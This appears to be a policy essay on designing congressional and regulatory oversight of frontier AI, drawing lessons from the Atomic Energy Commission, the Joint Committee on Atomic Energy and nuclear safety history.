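The 1965 accident study is the best argument for separating safety regulation from promotion. Officials who wanted reactors decided what the public would learn about their dangers, and they left out the numbers. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no duty to promote anything, and it still overlooked the valve problem before Three Mile Island. Separation has probably helped most where safety officials could build careers away from the promoters, as in Japan after 2012.

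A new office inside the Commerce Department would be only slightly separate from the officials who promote AI exports, because its head would report to the same secretary. Offshore drilling has a similar arrangement, with its leasing and safety offices both reporting to the Interior Secretary. An independent agency would be more separate, but Trump's dismissal of a nuclear regulatory commissioner in 2025 shows that a fixed term may not protect its members.

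People who favour putting the regulator in Commerce can argue, as Harold Price and William Mitchell did in 1956, that experts are scarce. The government's few specialists in testing AI models already work at Commerce. That argument was reasonable in 1956 and may be now. The mistake then was to set no date or test for reconsidering, and the Commission kept both jobs, promoting and regulating the industry, for another eighteen years. Congress could avoid repeating the mistake by writing a review into the law. For example, it could place the regulator in Commerce for four years and then require it to become independent unless both chambers voted otherwise.

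Career incentives may be harder to fix than the structure of agencies. AI companies pay researchers far more than the government can, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason not to annoy it. Congress could ban officials from joining the companies for a few years after they leave, but too long a ban would deter good candidates, who would then go straight to the companies.

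### Keeping several committees informed

Safety problems reached the public more than once because other congressional committees had the right to ask questions. House Appropriations heard experts' doubts about the Fermi reactor, Edmund Muskie's subcommittee heard John Gofman's radiation claims, and the Senate Interior Committee handled the environmental law under which the Commission lost in court.

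More committees do not guarantee better oversight. Several congressional committees had access to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's information after 1977, and none prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Extra committees also take up officials' time. The 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees.

The features of the Joint Committee most worth avoiding are its near-exclusive right to handle bills and its near-monopoly on secret information, and a joint committee on AI needs neither. Congress could give the new committee staff, evaluation reports and the power to draft bills, while leaving other committees free to report competing bills. The intelligence committees offer a partial model. Since 1980 the law has required spy agencies to keep a committee in each chamber "fully and currently informed",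 and the Senate's committee must include members who also sit on Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary.

On this point Hickenlooper's select committee and Van Hollen's joint committee look safer than Slotkin's, since both would work alongside existing committees. Slotkin's "full power" could mean a share of the work or all of it. Congress would have to decide which, and would also have to define AI. A bill about reactors was easy to recognise, but a bill about software that screens job applicants could go to a labour committee, a judiciary committee or the new one. If Congress gave the new committee every bill mainly about AI, it might eventually get a share of almost every subject. If its remit covered only the most capable models, it would be closer to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

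### Publishing reviews and letting outsiders challenge decisions

Publishing safety findings achieved little at first. The Reactor Safeguards Committee's public reports were bland, and Congress passed the insurance law despite the first Brookhaven accident study. But the Commission's behaviour in 1965 is a good reason to require publication. It worked hard to keep the new accident figures out of a letter, so it must have thought they could make a difference.

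According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. This will be of limited help if the companies choose the auditors, pay them and control what they publish. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants audits to be mandatory and independent. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would also have required independent audits, with requirements that varied with the developer's size.

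Some findings should stay secret for a while. Companies could fairly object that it would be dangerous to publish a report explaining exactly how a model could help someone attack a power grid. The Commission had real secrets too, but it also used the habit of secrecy to hide embarrassing facts. A law could require the auditors to decide what to remove, rather than the company or the regulator's colleagues who promote the industry, and to publish their overall judgement in every case.

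Outsiders who challenged reactors in licensing hearings almost always lost, but Linda Cohen's figures show that regulators spent months longer on cases in which somebody raised a good question about accidents. The emergency cooling hearings also revealed doubts among the Commission's own staff. These challenges caused delays, some of which had no value.

If Congress copied reactor hearings for AI, it would struggle to decide who may object. People who lived near a planned reactor could show that it might affect them. A model can affect anyone with a computer, so Congress would have to admit either nearly everybody or a limited class such as states, critical infrastructure operators and expert groups. A hearing on every model would also be far too slow. Hearings on general rules would suit AI better, such as a rule on how companies must test whether a model can help make a biological weapon.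 The regulator could then apply the rule to each model quickly.

States can also challenge federal decisions. In the Monticello case, a federal court stopped them from setting their own radiation limits, but in AI the states have acted first. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. A bipartisan draft from June went further and proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the three leading bills would have overridden stronger state laws.

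That change keeps a safeguard that nuclear power lacked, but a company may have to follow several sets of rules, which is easier for a large company than for a small one.

### Setting expiry dates

The ten-year limit on the Price-Anderson Act had mixed results. The approaching renewal prompted the Commission to update its accident study, but it also gave the Commission a reason to withhold the figures. Congress later improved the terms for accident victims and shifted insurance costs towards reactor owners.

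Yearly authorisation set an even shorter limit on the Commission's programmes, but it mainly gave the Joint Committee more power. An expiry date forces legislators to review an arrangement, but to review it critically they also need new information from someone who does not depend on the renewal.

The three-year limit in the June draft would have made Congress reconsider whether to override state laws. An expiry date could do more good if it applied to a new committee. The Joint Committee continued for thirty years because Congress had to act to abolish it, and its senior members could resist. If the new committee lapsed every four or six years, its members would have to justify renewing it to each chamber. They might be tempted to cite what they had done for the industry in their states. A report on the committee's record by an outside body, perhaps the Government Accountability Office,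 would give the rest of Congress another account to consider.

### Giving Congress its own experts

The Joint Committee's large staff made it well informed, but it rarely used its knowledge to question whether reactors were safe enough. The case therefore gives little reason to think that expertise alone makes an overseer independent.

The case suggests that the experts should answer to more of Congress than a single committee. Van Hollen wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology from the 1970s until 1995. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, ran the office, which published its reports. If such an office had reviewed the Commission's claims about emergency cooling, any member of Congress could have read its findings.

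But the office was easy to cut. Congress ended its funding in 1995, when a new Republican majority was looking for savings and no powerful group depended on it. Committees with allies in an industry tend to last longer. A revived office would also have to compete with AI companies for staff, and those companies would hold some of the information it needed. It would need a legal right to test models before release, or it would end up summarising what the companies had published.

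### The case for one strong committee

Van Hollen said in November that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. Supporters of a powerful joint committee have a good deal of evidence for this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By contrast, an atomic energy bill had to get through only one committee.

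Saxena's figures support a narrower point than they seem to, because those eleven bills had already passed their committees. The House majority's leaders decide which bills come to the floor, and a joint committee would not have changed that. It might have helped earlier, by producing one bill instead of eleven, and later, by preparing the Senate to accept the same text.

Many congressional committees have a claim to AI policy. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a one-page list for congressional staff, includes a House Judiciary subcommittee on courts, intellectual property, AI and the internet, and a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. A company that dislikes a bill can seek allies on each panel that handles it. Dividing power among committees is therefore no sure protection against an industry's influence,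 and it can help an industry that wants Congress to do nothing. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared a lack of regulation, among other outcomes.

If the danger from AI is as near as Slotkin believes, the risk that a joint committee will become too friendly with its agency in ten years may be worth taking. But the atomic committee became friendly with its agency within only a few years, and by the early 1950s it was helping to direct the programme it oversaw. Congress could reduce the risk by giving a joint committee fast procedures for one urgent bill, such as a guaranteed vote in both chambers, without permanent control of the subject.

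Strict regulation has its own dangers. Stigler thought that established companies like rules that keep competitors out, and a costly licence for advanced AI could do this. Hickenlooper raised a related concern in his letter, asking how to promote competition and open-source AI. Congress dealt with a similar worry in 1954 through its rules on nuclear patents. The original FRONTIER Act put the heaviest requirements on the largest AI developers to protect small ones, but a growing company's costs could still jump suddenly when it crossed the threshold for those requirements.

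A regulator can also block something useful. After Three Mile Island, regulators ordered changes that made reactors under construction far more expensive. Utilities continued to burn coal, and air pollution from coal has killed far more Americans than nuclear power has. Delaying an AI model could do similar hidden harm, for example if researchers discovered a medicine years later than they might have. A committee whose members all wanted to restrain AI would be badly placed to notice that harm, for the same reason that Holifield's committee was badly placed to notice the dangers of reactors. Members who disagreed about AI would find it harder to pass a bill, but they would be more likely to ask the regulator why it had approved one model and stopped another.
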